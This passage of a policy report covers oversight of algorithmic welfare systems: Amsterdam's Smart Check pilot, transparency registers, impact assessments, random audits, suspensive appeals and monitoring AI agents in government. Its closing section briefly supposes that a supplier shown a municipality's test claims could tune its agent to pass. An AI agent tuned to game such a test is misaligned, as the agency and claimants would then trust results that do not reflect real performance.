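The published accounts differ on whether the pilot included a proper comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person was also to review each application. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

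A better trial would randomly assign half of the applications to caseworkers alone and the other half to the software. Investigators would not know whether a caseworker or the software had flagged a case. They would also check the paperwork for a random sample of unflagged applications, so that the city could learn what each method had missed. Colorado's trial of AI-drafted questionnaires came close to this design, although it did not use live claims.

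An end date matters as much as the comparison. Smart Check's team wanted another 12 months, and someone had to take the political risk of refusing. If permission expires unless the council renews it, the team has to justify continuing. The council should also set the criteria for success before the trial starts, for example fewer investigations and no wider gap between groups than the caseworkers produce. That would make it harder to prolong a failing pilot or to drop a promising one because its first results looked embarrassing.

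### Registers and impact assessments

Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the model's data, the checks it went through and the people who would handle a flagged case. It also marks the system as out of use. But the text, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than current practice and better than staff at choosing cases. Those were the city's hopes in early 2023, and a resident who relied on the entry would not learn that the pilot contradicted them, because it gives no pilot results.

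People can learn from a register that a system exists, which is the least they need to know to question it. Journalists learned much more about Smart Check through a public records request. Privacy law kept the city from handing over applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests this as a template for outside audits, but acknowledges that it had to trust the city's numbers.

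Britain's register shows that a voluntary scheme may produce little. In February 2024, the government announced that central departments would have to publish records of their algorithmic tools. The register had 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Even the requirement took time to work. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to comply, says in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records.

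By April 2026 the total had reached 125, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, and departments had met a target to publish a record of every tool they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments. Councils are only encouraged to take part, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Someone in Maria's position in Britain might therefore find nothing about the software that sets her hours.

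Australia has required federal agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes research showing that many of these statements were difficult to locate or contained little of substance.

An impact assessment requires more of an agency, because the agency has to consider possible harm before it starts. However, Canadian departments fill in the questionnaire about their own systems, and answers that indicate less risk bring lighter duties. California's agencies had a similar incentive and at first reported no high-risk systems. An outside body could reduce the problem by checking a random sample of assessments. Publication alone may not be enough. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a paper on the software that sorts Canadian visa applications, is about "asymmetries in institutional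 accountability".

Amsterdam completed separate assessments of data protection, human rights and AI risks, but its pilot still failed. This might be expected because, as Haim (2024) explains in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, most assessments examine a system once, although its effects depend on how an agency's staff use it from day to day. He adds that courts and legislatures have had little success in making benefit decisions more accurate or consistent, while agencies' internal quality controls have sometimes done better. He would therefore rely more on continuous evaluation inside the agency. But internal warnings did not stop Robodebt, so someone outside the agency also needs to see the results, such as an auditor who receives them at the same time as the minister.

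### Involving the people affected

Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König think that better technical standards can't close the gap in legitimacy. According to Prien's summary in *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public*, they argue that whoever sets an algorithm's parameters can choose the pattern of outcomes in advance, so the traditional justification for administrative decisions no longer suffices. They propose that stakeholders help decide whether to adopt a system and how to design it. They say this requires critical civic groups and journalists, and a public that understands algorithms reasonably well.

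Surveys suggest that officials can't just guess what claimants want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when paid for accurate guesses. Consulting the general public could therefore miss the objections of the people most at risk.

Amsterdam did consult recipients, who changed the design but could not change the decision to go ahead. The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, and thought emotion about past scandals had influenced it. He may have been right about that, but the council's warning about discrimination proved correct.

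Recipients should not necessarily have a veto, because other residents pay for the benefits and have an interest in preventing fraud. A reasonable compromise would be to give elected councillors the recipients' written objections along with the proposal they vote on. Amsterdam's councillors could then have considered the 3% figure a year before the pilot, and might also have considered other uses for the money. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Amsterdam has since moved a little in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used software since July 2025 to pick out requests for tax relief that qualify, with an official making the final decision.

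### Random audits

An agency can measure its error rate without reviewing every decision. It draws a random sample, has skilled officials decide those cases again without seeing the software's answer, and counts the disagreements that turn out to be errors.

Suppose auditors check 400 decisions and find 40 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.029

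The true rate is probably between about 7% and 13%. The margin of error depends very little on the size of the caseload, so 400 decisions are about as informative for an agency with five million claims as for one with 50,000. To halve the margin, the auditors would need four times as many cases.

At two hours each, 400 audits take 800 hours, compared with 12,500 for a much more superficial check of all 50,000 claims.

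Small samples often miss rare faults. If a coding mistake affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 400 has about a two in three chance of containing no example of it. Auditors can partly make up for this by following up complaints and by taking extra cases from groups with more to lose, such as people whose benefits the software has cut. They also have to keep auditing after launch. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened.

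For decades, American states have checked food assistance by re-examining a random sample of cases. Federal staff check some of the reviewers' work, and a state with too many errors may have to pay a penalty. The method produces error rates that legislators can use, but the penalties also give states a reason to cheat. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle allegations that they had biased their reviews to lower their reported error rates. Auditors should therefore not work for the managers whose results they measure.

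An audit also helps the thousands of people outside the sample only if somebody has to act on it. The council could decide in advance that if the error rate exceeds a certain level, the agency must stop using the software and reopen every earlier decision with the same fault.

### Appeals that suspend a penalty

Maria can't wait for an annual audit if the municipality cuts her care next week. An appeal helps her much more if the cut does not take effect until someone has ruled on the appeal.

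Suppose an agency cuts 1,000 people's benefits by €200 a month, and 100 of the cuts are wrong. Appeals take six months, and 300 people appeal, including 80 of those wrongly cut. If the cuts are suspended during appeals, each of those 80 keeps receiving the €200 a month, or €1,200 in total. The agency also pays €264,000 to the other 220, and may never recover all of it. If it decided appeals in two months, that sum would fall to €88,000. Suspension therefore gives the agency a financial reason to hire enough reviewers, which it lacks when only the claimants bear the cost of delay.

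Suspension does not help the other 20 people in this example, because they never appeal. Some may not know of the decision, as happened with MiDAS. The agency should therefore not impose a penalty until it has good evidence that the person received the accusation, whether or not they reply. The right to suspension can also fail in practice, as it did for many of the people Arkansas removed from home care in 2019.

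Suspension also protects only what people already have. If Maria is applying for the first time, there is nothing to suspend, so she would need temporary care while she appeals. An agency also should not expect a right of appeal to make its software popular, because in the study the Max Planck Society describes, a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

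### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents put more strain on approval systems, because an agent makes many small decisions after it has been approved. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how they control digital projects. Separate units for matters such as data protection and security step in when a project starts, uses new data or reaches a new stage. These units can often veto a project, but they generally do not monitor it continuously once they have approved it.

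Relations between these units and project teams were often adversarial, and some officials said they shrank their projects before asking for approval. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI. Officials who had worked in mixed teams that included compliance experts from the start reported better results.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the daily oversight, because a separate unit could not keep up with everything it does. They want monitoring tools to use the terms staff use in their own work. For Jonas, that would mean a list of the doctors an agent wrote to and the facts it relied on, not a technical log. Some central control should remain, since staff who work with an agent every day may come to depend on it. The evidence comes from six people recruited through a course that one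 of the researchers coordinated, which is a weak basis for conclusions about government in general, but the oversight problem the researchers describe follows from how agents work. If a supplier updates the model in March, for example, an approval from January applies only to the old version.

An agency choosing an AI agent may look at benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare their systems. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers for tests that would suit a public body. A suitable test would use realistic public-sector work, link tasks together as a real procedure does, and report both cost and fairness between groups. No test met all these criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness and 20.7% reported cost, while 77.6% reported neither.

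The search found just eight tests of connected public-sector tasks, on subjects such as courts, logistics and climate finance. There may be a few more, because a language model did most of the sorting and was stricter than human experts, when compared with them, about what counts as public-sector work. Even so, a municipality that picks an agent for its high benchmark score probably doesn't know how well the agent handles care claims, or whether it treats immigrants and native speakers alike.

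The municipality could build its own test from a few hundred old claims that experienced nurses have decided afresh. It would run every new version of the agent on this test and compare the results for different groups as well as overall. The supplier should not see the claims, because it could then tune the agent to pass. The nurses would also need to replace some of the claims each year, as the law and the town's population change.
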